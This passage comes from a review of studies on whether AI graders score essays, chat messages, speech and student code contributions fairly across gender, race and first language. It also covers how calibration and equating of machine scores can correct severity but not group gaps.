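On these assumptions, real differences in skill would account for about half of Gemma's gap in the low and medium bands and about three-quarters in the high band. The rest could be bias, or the assumptions could be wrong. If only 60% of the variance reflected skill, which would be low for the average of two trained raters, differences in skill would account for nearly all of the gap in the low and high bands.

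The order of the languages also fits real differences in skill. Gayed ranked the 11 languages by how far Gemma's scores were above or below the average for each band, and the order was almost the same in all three bands. It nearly matches the order by share of high-rated essays (rank correlation of about .96). A biased model could also produce this match if it exaggerated real differences.

Gayed ruled out one explanation, that Gemma gave higher scores to language groups that had written more of its 480 fine-tuning essays. Korean and Spanish speakers had written nearly the same number (56 and 52), yet Gemma scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Chinese speakers had written the most, 83, and also scored below average.

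Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), whose study Gayed discusses, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and tested it on 880 TOEFL essays by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers. Their model scored all four groups more leniently than the human raters did, especially German speakers, whom it favored by 0.29 standard deviations. German speakers also had the largest advantage with Gemma. But both studies used the same essay collection and the same three bands, so if the German speakers' essays were near the top of their bands, both results would be misleading in the same way. Gayed proposes settling this by obtaining ETS's original scores or having new raters score a sample of the essays.

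These results and those for Asian American students come from very different groups, so they may not reflect a single bias against Asian writers. Many Asian American students are native speakers of English, and as a group they were the strongest writers in their sample, while the East Asian TOEFL candidates were among the weakest in theirs. Gemma also scored Hindi speakers, who are Asian too, well above the average for their bands.

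### Does the model recognise the writer?

GPT-4o might mark an essay differently if it can detect that English is not the writer's first language. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, using 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six topics. In separate sessions, GPT-4o predicted the writer's gender, predicted whether the writer was a native English speaker, and scored the essay using the rubric and three marked examples.

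GPT-4o answered "uncertain" about gender for 92% of essays. It guessed whether the writer was a native speaker for 99% of them and was right 82% of the time on average. Always answering "native" would have been right more often, because 90% of the writers were native speakers. GPT-4o did better than that on only one of the six topics, distance learning, where it was right 86% of the time and a quarter of the writers were non-native.

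Guesses with low accuracy can still contain information, because a guesser may identify most of the non-native writers while also mislabeling many native speakers. On the summer projects topic, only 26 of the 875 writers were non-native, and GPT-4o made about 115 wrong guesses, so more than four in five of the writers it called non-native must have been native speakers.

Yang and colleagues then compared scoring errors for native and non-native writers using the conditional score difference (CSD), which compares students with the same human score. The CSD was 0.093 when GPT-4o had correctly guessed whether the writer was native or non-native, and was not significant when it had guessed wrongly or not at all. They conclude that scoring errors for non-native writers grow when the model correctly identifies them as non-native.

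The pattern could arise without the model using the writer's background. Whether GPT-4o guesses correctly depends on how an essay reads, so the non-native writers it identified probably made mistakes typical of learners, and the native writers it identified probably wrote fluently. Comparing their scores therefore largely means comparing essays with many language errors to essays with few. Among the wrong guesses, the non-native writers are fluent and the native writers are error-prone. A grader that deducted more for language errors than the human raters did would produce larger differences among the correct guesses, even if it could not tell native from non-native writers.

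The samples are also small for five of the six topics, which had between 26 and 60 non-native writers each. Splitting these writers by whether the guess was right makes the groups smaller still. The sixth topic, distance learning, supplied two-thirds of all the non-native writers. In a regression, the extra error for correctly identified non-native writers was significantly positive on three topics, significantly negative on one and not significant on the other two.

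It is unclear whether larger errors helped or hurt non-native writers, because Yang and colleagues do not state whether a negative error means that a mark was too low or too high. The regression probably used signed errors, since it gives a significantly negative average error on one topic. Absolute errors could not have a negative average unless the researchers had rescaled them.

The results for gender are clearer. Differences between male and female students were close to zero whether or not GPT-4o had guessed their gender. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which the accuracy of GPT-4's scores for short essays by English learners did not differ significantly by gender or first language.

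### Small gaps and null results

Another test of GPT-4o on American school essays found no additional score penalty for Asian students. *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) used about 5,200 unpublished essays from ASAP 2.0, a collection that the researchers' organisation helped build. The prompt gave GPT-4o a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that human raters had given that score.

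GPT-4o's average for Asian and Pacific Islander students did not differ significantly from the human average. The differences for most other groups were statistically significant but small. The model again used a narrow range of scores and gave no 6s. The examples may explain why Asian students did not lose more points than others, but the two studies also used different essays, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the examples.

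Burleigh and colleagues call the bias minimal, but they count a difference as meaningful in practice only if its effect size reaches 0.5, five times the testing programmes' threshold for subgroups. Their most striking figure, an effect size of 0.71 between Black and Asian students, compares the two groups' GPT-4o scores with each other rather than with human scores. The human raters' scores showed the same pattern.

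For younger children, whether scores differ by group depends on the measure. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Huang and Wilson (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 score 541 essays by American third- and fourth-graders, about 40% of whom were classed as English learners. When the prompt included marked examples, the average error on the total score did not differ significantly between English learners and other children for any of the three models, but it did for PEG, an older scoring engine.

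Among children with the same human score, however, all three LLMs scored English learners slightly differently from other children. English-learner status explained another 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in the models' errors. Huang and Wilson do not report which group gained. Noise in the human scores is a less likely explanation here than in most of these studies, because two human raters agreed very closely on the total score (a QWK of .91). However, only 57 essays had a second rater.

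Oketch, Lalor and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?*, compared eight models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, on 2,466 pieces from a Cambridge exam for English learners. They found little difference between Asian and non-Asian candidates, or between candidates aged up to 25 and older candidates. On commentaries and suggestions, two of the less common types of writing in the exam, some models' errors differed by up to 5%.

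This result is weak evidence because Oketch and colleagues show the group differences only in a chart, without confidence intervals. The "Asian" group also combines speakers of many first languages, and Gemma's scores differed from human scores in opposite directions for Hindi and Korean speakers. Each candidate's human score covered two pieces of writing together, so a model's score for one piece could differ from it simply because the other piece was better or worse.

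The largest study to find no bias comes from France. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of a scoring program on essays from the TCF, a French test that people take for purposes such as immigration and citizenship. All eight were built on CamemBERT, a French language model that learns from marked essays and does not follow written instructions. Across 27,683 essays, the team found no bias by gender, task type or the language candidates used most in daily life.

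Small differences by language and task appeared only among the 791 essays on which two raters disagreed by two levels. Each trained version was tested on a tenth of the collection, which included about 79 of these essays across eight language categories, so the differences may well be noise. A second set of 961 essays, each scored by 9 to 55 raters, showed no bias.

Group averages can still hide unfairness to individuals. One TCF candidate typed "è" in place of "e" throughout, perhaps because of a keyboard problem or poor eyesight. A native speaker could easily follow the text, but the program made a severe error in scoring it.

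Other trained scorers have slightly widened the gaps between groups. Kwako and Ormerod (*Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, 2024) trained XLNet, a language model from 2019, on PERSUADE essays and tested it on 10,356 others. Among students with the same human score, XLNet scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys, and Black students 0.07 lower than White students. The estimated gaps for English learners and for poorer students were larger, at 0.10, but not statistically significant. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) describes a similar widening in scores on Californian science answers, where trained models under-marked English learners who knew as much as their classmates.

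Noise in the human scores could explain XLNet's 0.07 gap between Black and White students. The two raters of each PERSUADE essay agreed with a QWK of .745. If the published score has about that reliability, then among students with the same human score, even a scorer that measured skill perfectly would show about a quarter of any real gap in skill between two groups. A real gap of 0.28 standard deviations would then produce the 0.07 gap. If the published score combines both ratings and is more reliable, the real gap would need to be about 0.5.

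The main comparisons are as follows.

| Study | Model | Groups and essays | Human reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Zhang | GPT-4o, no examples | Race; 13,121 American school essays | Expert scores, 1 to 6 | Asian Americans lost 1.1 points, others about 0.9 |
| Gayed | Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | 11 first languages; 12,100 TOEFL essays | Three bands | European-language writers 0.21–0.33 points above East Asian ones |
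| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o, three examples | First language and gender; 5,592 American school essays | One score per essay | Language gap larger when the model guessed correctly; almost no gender gap |
| Burleigh and colleagues | GPT-4o, with examples | Race, gender, income, English learners; about 5,200 American school essays | Expert scores, 1 to 6 | Small differences in every group |
| Huang and Wilson | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 | English learners; 541 essays, grades 3–4 | One rater, two for 57 essays | No significant gap in average error on total scores; small gap at equal human scores |
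| Oketch and colleagues | Eight models with examples | Asian or not, age; 2,466 exam pieces | One score for two pieces | Little difference; up to 5% on two types of writing |
| Wilkens and colleagues | Eight trained scorers | Language, gender; 27,683 and 961 French exam essays | Two raters; 9 to 55 raters | No gap, except where raters disagreed strongly |
| Kwako and Ormerod | XLNet, trained | Race, gender and others; 10,356 American school essays | One score per essay | Girls +0.06 and Black students −0.07 standard deviations |

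### When the human scores are biased too

Each gap in the table is a difference between two scores, and either may be biased. Let T be the score an essay deserves, m the model's average bias towards a group, and h the human raters' average bias towards it. The average difference for that group is then:

S − H = (T + m) − (T + h) = m − h

Suppose the model scores group B's essays 0.3 points lower than human raters do. The model may be scoring them 0.3 points too low, the raters may be scoring them 0.3 points too high, or each may be off by 0.15 points in opposite directions. If the model and the raters both mark group B down by 0.3 points, the difference is zero, and a study comparing their scores reports no bias.

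Kwako and Ormerod acknowledge that XLNet may be fairer than the human raters even though it widened the gaps between groups. The raters for ASAP 2.0 were trained to avoid bias but still gave Asian students higher average scores than Black students. Burleigh and colleagues cannot say how much of that difference comes from the raters and how much from unequal schooling. The fairness tests that Debelak and Ziegler propose cannot separate the two either, because they treat the human scores in each group as correct.

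Human scores are the weakest check for bias when a program was trained on them. If French examiners were harsh on Arabic speakers, a program trained on their scores would learn to be equally harsh, and comparing its scores with theirs would show no bias. The null result from the TCF therefore mainly shows that the programs add no large bias of their own. A prompted chatbot has not learned from those raters, so its agreement with them is somewhat better evidence that both are fair. But it has learned from a lot of human writing and may share common prejudices about language.

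When human and machine scores differ, reading the essays sometimes shows which score is wrong. Human readers could see that some essays had well-built paragraphs that were off topic, so e-rater's higher scores were probably wrong. When the cause is less obvious, researchers need a different kind of study.

Adding raters reduces random error, but it does not remove a prejudice that all the raters share. On the 961 French essays with many raters, a single rater agreed with the pooled score at a QWK of .88 or .89, and the best program reached .92. The public version of PERSUADE has only one score per essay, so even random error cannot be reduced this way.

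A better test would have people with different backgrounds score the same essays. For example, one panel might have experience teaching East Asian learners and another might have none. If the gap between the model's scores and the human scores shrank or vanished with one panel, the human scores would explain part of the gap, but the test would not show which panel was right.

The most direct method is to have human raters also score the rewritten answers in these experiments, since usually only models have scored the different versions. The drop in the human score would show how much the raters react to a feature, such as grammar typical of language learners, and could be compared with the drop in the model's score. This method tests one feature at a time, and someone still has to decide whether the feature should count.

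Researchers could also match students on something other than essays. Testing organisations do this with differential item functioning, which compares students from different groups who did equally well on questions accepted as fair. If Korean and German speakers with equal scores on the rest of an English test got equal essay marks from people but unequal ones from the model, the model would more likely be the source of the gap. In 2024, Kwako and Ormerod knew of no public essay collection with the data needed for this. The method also works only if the other questions are fair and students who do equally well on them are equally good writers. Later course grades could be another check, but the teachers who gave them may share the raters' prejudices.

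## Are contributions to group work, discussion and speech judged fairly?

Unlike an essay with one author, group work requires a grader to decide how much credit each person deserves for a shared result. The grader has to do this from many small pieces of evidence, such as chat messages, code changes or turns in a conversation. GPT-4o labelled team chat messages about as consistently across gender and race as human raters did, though few of the participants came from ethnic minorities. There is less evidence about tools that use such records to judge individual students, and these tools can miss whole kinds of work.

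### Why a message is harder to judge than an essay

Students contribute different amounts. If one team member sends 40 messages and another sends five, the first has eight times as much weight in a simple average over messages. Messages from the same person or team also tend to be similar, so 100 messages from five people provide less information about a group of students than one message from each of 100 people.

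A student's performance also depends on teammates. Someone whose partners agree to everything cannot show negotiating skill. PISA 2015, an international test of 15-year-olds, avoided this problem by giving students programmed partners and a set of prepared messages to choose from. Hao and colleagues point out that real collaboration is less predictable. An earlier project, Assessment and Teaching of 21st-Century Skills, let pairs of real students chat freely but scored only their answers and actions, because scoring the chat was too expensive with the technology of the time. With language models, cost is now much less of an obstacle to scoring chat.

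### Labelling 8,479 chat messages

Hao and colleagues, who work at ETS, used chats from 431 adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Teams of four spent about 40 minutes on each of three tasks. In the first, they negotiated the plan for a fundraising event whose options were worth different amounts to each member. In the second, they chose a flat when each member knew only some of the advantages and drawbacks. In the third, they solved a puzzle by working out which number each letter stood for.

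Two trained raters and GPT-4o (the version from May 2024) sorted all 8,479 messages into five categories:

| Category | Example from the prompt |
|---|---|
| Maintaining communication | "my screen froze" |
| Staying on task | "we should focus on the task" |
| Eliciting information | "What did you try?" |
| Sharing information | "I want the raffle" |
| Acknowledging | "You make a fair point" |

The prompt defined each category and gave about ten examples of it. The researchers treated the more expert rater's labels as the reference.

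Categories have no average, so a standardised mean difference makes no sense here. Hao and colleagues adapted the Williamson framework into three checks:

- whether GPT-4o agrees with the expert equally often for each group, after allowing for the links between messages from the same person and team
- whether, within each group, GPT-4o agrees with the expert as well as the second human rater does
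- whether GPT-4o's agreement with the second rater varies by group, and whether the expert's does.

The second check uses Cohen's kappa, which works like QWK but weights all disagreements equally, because no wrong category is further off than another.

The table gives the kappas for all three tasks together.

| Group | People | Two human raters | Expert and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 178 | .647 | .654 |
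| Women | 242 | .679 | .685 |
| White | 298 | .653 | .678 |
| Black | 35 | .652 | .613 |
| Hispanic | 36 | .667 | .685 |
| Asian | 32 | .746 | .664 |

In the first check, neither gender (p = .37) nor race (p of about .70 or higher) had a significant effect. Agreement estimated from the regression was about 77% for men and 78% for women. The third check also found no sign of differences between groups.

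The result for gender is fairly solid, but the result for race is less certain. The regression estimates agreement at 78% for White participants and 77% for Black participants. The uncertainty range for Black participants is about 73% to 81%, so the analysis could have failed to detect a shortfall of five percentage points.

### The negotiation task

Both GPT-4o and the human raters found the negotiation messages hardest to label, and the model's accuracy there differed by race.

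| Group | Two human raters | Expert and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| White | .488 | .605 |
| Black | .466 | .435 |
| Hispanic | .405 | .572 |
| Asian | .634 | .476 |

The regression implies that GPT-4o agreed with the expert on about 71% of White participants' negotiation messages and 62% of Black participants'. The effect of race differed significantly between this task and the letter puzzle (p = .018). Hao and colleagues argue that the gap arose because the model did unusually well on White participants' messages, not because it was biased against Black participants, since it matched the expert on Black participants' messages about as well as the second rater did.

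That argument is weak. A grader that is more accurate for one group is less accurate for the other, however well people do. The two human raters also agreed about equally on both groups' messages, so Black participants' messages do not seem to have been harder to label. A better defence is that the gap may be due to chance, because the analysis tested six combinations of race and task, and a p-value of .018 does not survive correction for that many tests. The Black participants' figures also rest on only 253 messages.

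GPT-4o also agreed with the expert less than the second human rater did on Asian participants' messages, both in the negotiation task (p = .020) and overall (p = .045). Hao and colleagues attribute the negotiation result to limited statistical power, but low power makes real differences harder to detect and doesn't explain a significant one. Chance could again be responsible, since the paper makes 16 such comparisons by race. Overall, the model was nearly as accurate for Asian participants as for White ones, but the two human raters agreed especially well on Asian participants' messages.

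### From labels to marks

Two students who deserve the same mark could get different ones even if GPT-4o agreed with the expert equally often for both. Suppose each student sends 20 messages, and the expert labels 10 from each as sharing information. GPT-4o mislabels four messages from each student, so it agrees with the expert 80% of the time for both. It labels four of the first student's acknowledgements as shared information, and four pieces of information shared by the second student as small talk. If the mark depends on the number of messages that share information, the first student gets credit for 14 and the second for 6.

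Separate tables for each group would show which categories the model confuses when it labels that group's messages. Hao and colleagues had too few messages from minority participants to make these tables. They say consistent labelling is necessary for fair scores but not enough to ensure them.

The prompt could lead to errors that favour some students, because its first category covers both greetings and messages that are "generally off-topic or typos". One can infer that a student who misspells a useful suggestion might have it classed with the greetings, and that second-language writers and dyslexic students could lose credit this way more often. The participants were paid adults with no grade at stake, so students in a real course may write differently.

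A model can score each post on a class discussion board like a short essay, but the value of a reply depends on what it answers. One good correction may help a discussion more than ten agreeable posts. Students could also lose marks for being polite, because they often hedge when they disagree with a classmate, and the models in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* marked down hedged answers. It is uncertain whether they would do the same to discussion posts.

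### Speech

Speech can influence a grader in more ways than text can. Some systems transcribe speech and score the transcript, so an accent can affect the mark only through transcription errors. *Invisible Filters* used interview transcripts, for example, so its results don't show whether accent affects scores. Other systems use models that process the audio directly, so an accent or a quiet voice could change the score even if the model recognised every word.

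As with grammar, whether an accent should count depends on what the assessment is meant to measure. Even a speaking test should take marks off only for pronunciation that listeners cannot follow.

*VIBE* (2026) measured accent bias in audio models on five kinds of task. Its speakers read set texts aloud, which limits differences in content. In a check with 24 speakers, the average bias score was highest when the models gave advice (8.25) and lowest when they reviewed candidates (1.97). Reviewing candidates is the closest of these tasks to marking students, so the low score is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how many marks a speaker would lose. The models' ranking from most to least biased was similar in a second collection of recordings (a rank correlation of .76), so the bias seems to be a fairly stable property of each model.

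The way speech is recorded can affect a model's judgement, as can the speaker's voice. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) varied the volume, richness of content and emotional delivery of speech and had six models judge it. The models consistently preferred louder audio, so a student with a soft voice or a poor microphone could lose marks. A school could reduce this risk by setting all recordings to the same volume. The models also preferred content-rich speech more strongly than human listeners did, which resembles the preference for longer text found in some studies of essays. This may be less of a fault in a presentation, since content is often what the teacher wants to assess. In their written reasons, the models rarely identified the sound that had changed their judgement, so a teacher who read them would be unlikely to notice the problem.

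*Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) found that changing the face in a video changes how accurately a model transcribes the same audio.

Evidence from language tests is thin because each group of speakers is usually small. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) scored 90-second role-plays about part-time jobs by 130 learners of English from ten Asian first-language groups. The correlation between predicted and human scores ranged from .40 in one group to .94 in another, but the groups had only 4 to 20 speakers each. With ten speakers and a true correlation of .80, chance alone would produce figures anywhere from about .34 to .95. The paper rightly draws no conclusion about fairness from these numbers. It also warns that speech recognition worked less well on the strongest accents among the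 weakest speakers, which could make scores less accurate for some language groups than for others.

### Who wrote the code?

Students on a software project usually keep their files in a repository, which logs every change and who made it. Ferrão, de Miranda and Soler (2025), in *LLM Contribution Summarization in Software Projects*, used these logs to describe what each student had done. Their tool works in stages:

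1. A program lists who changed each line of each file.
2. GPT-4o-mini describes what each file does and how hard it was to write.
3. GPT-4o-mini then describes what each student added to each file.
4. GPT-4o combines these descriptions into a summary for each student, and can assign a role such as "Junior Backend Developer".

The stages are there because the models invented or lost information when they received the raw logs.

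The researchers tried the tool in 2024 with 65 computer science students at Insper, a college in São Paulo. Teams of four to six built software for outside clients over three weeks. The tool produced 130 summaries at a cost of about $4 per semester, and the students checked them for mistakes. Eight summaries left out part of a student's work and four left out tasks altogether. In another case, the tool credited a feature to the wrong student because of a comment in the code. Ferrão and colleagues point out that students could exploit this weakness by writing false comments.

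Teams found errors in about 10% of summaries, but the true rate may be higher. Each team checked its summaries in a two-hour session, and nobody knows how thoroughly. The count also excludes omissions caused by the tool's design, such as leaving out work a team never merged into the main version of its project.

Students and instructors also complained that the tool inflated trivial work, such as small edits to a project's introductory file or code that another program had generated. It sometimes described a whole new feature as a series of minor file changes. Together these errors narrow the apparent gap between strong and weak contributors, much as scale compression does with essay marks. The roles were no more reliable, as one "junior" developer in a productive team had done more than a "senior" one in a less productive team.

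Ferrão and colleagues did not compare errors across groups of students, and their sample would not have allowed it. Only seven of the 65 students were women, and they account for 14 summaries. At the overall rate, one or two of those would contain an omission, so even a doubled rate for women could not be distinguished from chance. The summaries served as feedback and informed the instructors, but they did not determine marks.

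*AI-Driven Contribution Evaluation and Conflict Resolution* (Slapek, Seyedebrahimi and Yang, 2025) proposes a system for disputes over who did the work. It would combine submitted work, chats, emails, meeting logs and classmates' ratings to assess each student on nine measures, including the quantity and quality of work, tone, presence and support for the team. It would then calculate how unequal the contributions were, and a language model would write an advisory judgement for the instructor. The paper describes a design and reports no trial with students, so it has no results on accuracy or fairness to different groups of students.

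The proposed measures include average response time and longest silence, which could disadvantage students with jobs, caring duties or a disability. The design allows for personal circumstances only if somebody reports them. The measures also include the complexity of a student's text and the sentiment of their messages, which could vary with first language or dialect. Ranking team members against one another could add to the problem, since *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports more dialect bias when models compare texts directly.

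### Work that leaves no record

Suppose the four students on a team make 40, 30, 20 and 10 changes to its code. The log would look the same whether the student with 10 changes did very little or planned the project, dealt with the client and spent evenings helping the other three.

In the Insper trial, the tool sometimes omitted work from pair programming, where two students write code together at one computer and only one of them submits it. It also left out four students who had submitted no code in the period, whatever else they had done. One student told the interviewers, "I felt that I had done more than what was written."

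Some groups of students may do more of the work that leaves no record. Suppose groups A and B do equally valuable work, but 30% of group A's work leaves no record, compared with 10% of group B's. A model that read the record perfectly would credit group A with 70% of its work and group B with 90%. Human raters who read the same record would make the same mistake, so comparing their scores with the model's would not reveal it. As hypothetical examples, group A might be women who do more of the organising, or students who prefer to explain things in person because they find writing in English difficult.

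Records of code are still useful evidence. Ferrão and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which students who contributed more to the repository also got much better ratings from their teammates. But even when the correlation is strong across a class, the records can be badly wrong about the one student in each team who did the planning.

Teammates can see work that the log misses, which is one reason why many courses ask students to rate each other. Slapek and colleagues found that 10 of 11 widely used tools adjust marks with some version of this formula:

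individual mark = team mark × (student's average rating / team's average rating)

If a team gets 70 and one student's average rating is 72 while the team's is 80, that student gets 63. Such ratings have their own biases. Slapek and colleagues cite evidence that students inflate ratings hoping to get good ones back, and that popular students benefit. Only one of the 11 tools, Peerceptiv, let students submit evidence to explain their side.

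Researchers could measure the work a model misses by asking team members to keep a short daily log of everything they did, including planning, helping others and working offline. Teammates would confirm the entries, since people may exaggerate their own efforts. Researchers could then compare the logs with the model's summaries to see which kinds of work it missed and, with a large enough sample, whether some groups of students lost more credit than others.

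## What can calibration and normalisation of scores correct?

When a grader marks work too harshly, a school can correct the scores afterwards without changing the model or the prompt, but no adjustment can give credit for work the grader never saw. Calibration adjusts the scores to match human scores on an anchor set, a fixed sample of student work that people have marked. Normalisation rescales the scores to a common average and spread, without human scores of the same work. Both can remove severity, but applying the same adjustment to every student leaves differential severity in place, so the grader's scores remain harsher for some groups than for others.

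### Three ways to calibrate

The simplest method is a mean offset, which adds the same number of points to every score:

S′ = S + (H̄ − S̄)

S′ is the adjusted score, and H̄ and S̄ are the average human and model scores on the anchor set. The method assumes that the model is equally severe on weak and strong work, and that the anchor essays resemble those the model will mark.

Linear equating also corrects the spread:

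S′ = H̄ + (σ_H / σ_S) × (S − S̄)

Here σ_H and σ_S are the standard deviations of the human and model marks on the anchor set. Suppose the model's marks average 55 with a standard deviation of 6, and the human marks average 60 with a standard deviation of 12. A model mark of 61 is one standard deviation above average, so it becomes 72. The method assumes that the two sets of marks differ only in average and spread.

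Equipercentile equating drops that assumption and matches ranks:

S′ = F_H⁻¹(F_S(S))

F_S(S) is the share of anchor essays that the model scored S or lower, and F_H⁻¹ gives the human score with the same share at or below it. If 90% of the model's marks are 66 or lower and 90% of the human marks are 74 or lower, 66 becomes 74. This can correct a grader that is harsh only at the top of the scale. The method needs more anchor essays, because the conversion at each end of the scale depends on only a few of them.

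Sunkavalli tried all three on the Portuguese practice essays from the 12-model audit, which are scored out of 1,000. These tests were not part of the pre-registered plan. Each of 200 rounds used 100 essays as anchors and 400 others to measure the remaining error. The second column below gives the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error), averaged over the models. The last two columns give percentages of all essays for Amazon's Nova Lite, with a pass mark of 600.

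| Adjustment | Error in points | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 | 14% | 14% |

An offset removes the severity, but most of the error remains because the model and the human markers disagree about individual essays. Some of that disagreement is noise in the human scores, which came from practice websites. The difference between 160 and 154 is too small to show that either method is better with this number of anchors.

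Sunkavalli attributes the poor result for equipercentile equating to overfitting, meaning that the conversion followed accidents of the anchor sample. There is a simpler explanation. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, and their correlation with the models' scores averages about .515. If an adjustment gives the model's scores the same average and spread as the human scores, the error is

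σ_H × √(2(1 − r)) = 180 × √(2 × 0.485) ≈ 177

where r is the correlation. That is almost exactly the equipercentile figure, and it would stay the same with a million anchors.

By the same reasoning, textbook linear equating should also have produced an error of about 177. The reported error of 154 instead matches a regression line with slope r × σ_H / σ_S, whose error is σ_H × √(1 − r²) ≈ 154. The audit's "linear equating" therefore seems to have been a regression.

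A regression has the lowest error because it moves uncertain marks towards the average, but this makes scale compression worse. On the audit's figures, essays that the human markers put 100 points above average would end up about 39 points above average after an offset, 27 after a regression and 52 after an adjustment that restores the full spread. Noise in the human scores makes all three shortfalls look larger than they are. A school that chose its method by average error alone would pick the regression, which underrates its best writers the most.

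### When an offset has nothing to correct

Some graders have the right average but still mark individual students badly. Hassanein, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of AI large language models with human subject matter experts*, studied 2,358 short answers by 262 dental students in Cairo. Three experts and the 2025 versions of ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek-3 scored each answer out of 12. The experts averaged 6.8 and both models averaged about 7.0. Correcting this difference with an offset would have moved every mark by less than 0.2 points.

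Yet ChatGPT-4 was more than 3 points away from the experts on 26.9% of answers, and DeepSeek-3 on 7.5%. Both tended to give wrong answers too many points. Stretching the scale would not have helped either, because ChatGPT-4's marks were already more spread out than the experts'. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the comparison of averages used only about 90 answers, so the true averages may differ by somewhat more than reported.

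### How many anchor essays?

Sunkavalli found that an offset based on 10 anchors reduced the error from 191 to 167 points. With 30 anchors the error was 162, and with 100 it was 160. These figures follow a simple rule to within a point. If σ is the standard deviation of the essay-by-essay disagreement, here about 160 points, then an offset from n anchors leaves an error of

σ × √(1 + 1/n)

Ten anchors may therefore give an average error nearly as low as a hundred would. But the offset has a standard error of σ/√n, about 51 points with 10 anchors and 16 with 100. With 10 anchors, roughly one school in three would give its whole year group an offset more than 50 points too large or too small, which could decide whether many students pass.

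By this rule, an offset helps on average only if the model's severity is greater than σ/√n. With 10 anchors, three of the 12 models (Llama 3.3, Nova 2 Lite and Llama 4 Maverick) were too close to the human average to meet this condition, so calibrating them would on average have made their marks slightly worse.

This may be why other research found less benefit from small anchor sets. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fitted a straight-line correction to scores from LLM judges and found the benefit unreliable with fewer than about 40 anchors. Fitting a line means estimating two quantities instead of one, and the models may have had less severity to remove. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a simple linear correction with a neural network that can reshape the whole distribution of scores. With 100 anchors, the linear method reproduced the distribution better and was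 equally accurate on individual items, but with 1,500 the network did better on every measure. Neither experiment used student work.

The anchors also have to come from the task being marked. Between the Portuguese and the English essays, the models' severity relative to human markers changed by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations, so an offset measured on one set would have been badly wrong on the other. The two sets differ in language, rubric, scale and type of essay, and we can't tell which of these caused the change.

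### At the pass mark

If the human reference is taken as correct, an offset reduced Nova Lite's wrong pass/fail decisions from 57% of essays to 26%. It corrected most of the wrongful fails but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%.

The wrongful passes probably come from scale compression. The human markers had passed most of the essays, so the average was probably above 600. A grader that pulls marks towards such an average will lift some failing essays over the pass mark once its severity is corrected. Equipercentile equating passes the same number of essays as the human markers did, so it balances the two kinds of mistake at 14% each, but it doesn't reduce the total number of mistakes.

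A school could move the offset up or down to get fewer wrongful fails but more wrongful passes, or the reverse. Which mistake is worse depends on the decision. A student wrongly failed on a leaving exam may lose a university place, while a child wrongly passed on a reading test may miss the extra teaching they needed. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 models is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions without human help, even after calibration.

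### Why the gap between groups survives

In the two-group example, adding 0.95 to every score removed the overall error but left averages of 4.15 and 3.85, still 0.3 points apart. The gap survives the addition of any constant c:

(S̄_A + c) − (S̄_B + c) = S̄_A − S̄_B

Linear equating multiplies the gap between the groups by the same factor as every other difference between marks, about 0.99 in the example. A regression would reduce the gap to about 0.25 points, but it would shrink the differences between good and bad essays by the same proportion, so group B would be no better off relative to everyone else. Equipercentile equating keeps essays in the model's order. If the model scored an essay from group B below an equally good one from group A, an increasing conversion can give the two the same mark only if it merges those two scores for all essays.

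Applying the same correction to every score can remove one kind of group difference, which arises when scale compression lowers a stronger group's scores more than a weaker group's. Linear equating stretches the scale back and restores both groups' averages. If compression explains why Asian American students lost more points than others in ETS's test of GPT-4o, stretching the scores would have removed that difference without anyone needing to know a student's race. It would also have magnified the random errors in individual marks.

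It makes sense to calibrate first and then look for group differences. A suitable test is the average signed error in each group, which Debelak and Ziegler propose. The test should use different essays from the anchors, since a correction always looks better on the essays used to derive it. When Debelak and Ziegler applied their fairness tests to DistilBERT, a small language model, they found signs of unequal scoring between essay topics. A separate offset for each topic could correct that without taking students' identities into account.

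### Adjusting for severity with a Rasch model

The methods so far compare one grader with one set of human scores. Large examinations often have many graders, each of whom marks only some of the work, so a grader's low average may mean either severity or a weak batch. Many-facet Rasch measurement separates the two. In the form used by *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), it predicts the odds that a rater gives one score rather than the score just below it:

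log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − α − δ − τ_k

θ is the quality of the work, α the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of the criterion and τ_k the difficulty of the step up to score k. All are on the same logarithmic scale. If θ is 1 and everything else is 0, the odds of the higher score are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. With a rater whose severity is 1, they fall to even.

A computer estimates all these quantities together from the whole table of ratings. It can then calculate the score each piece of work would have received from a rater of average severity. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) does this for essays by second-language writers and calls the results fair average scores.

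The method needs different graders to mark some of the same essays. If Llama marks only one school's essays and Claude only another's, you can't tell harsh marking from weak writing. The method also needs a human reference for its scores to mean the same as human scores. LLM graders alone provide no fixed zero for severity, so if all of them are harsh, the average grader is harsh too. Sunkavalli dealt with this by setting the severity of the human scores to zero.

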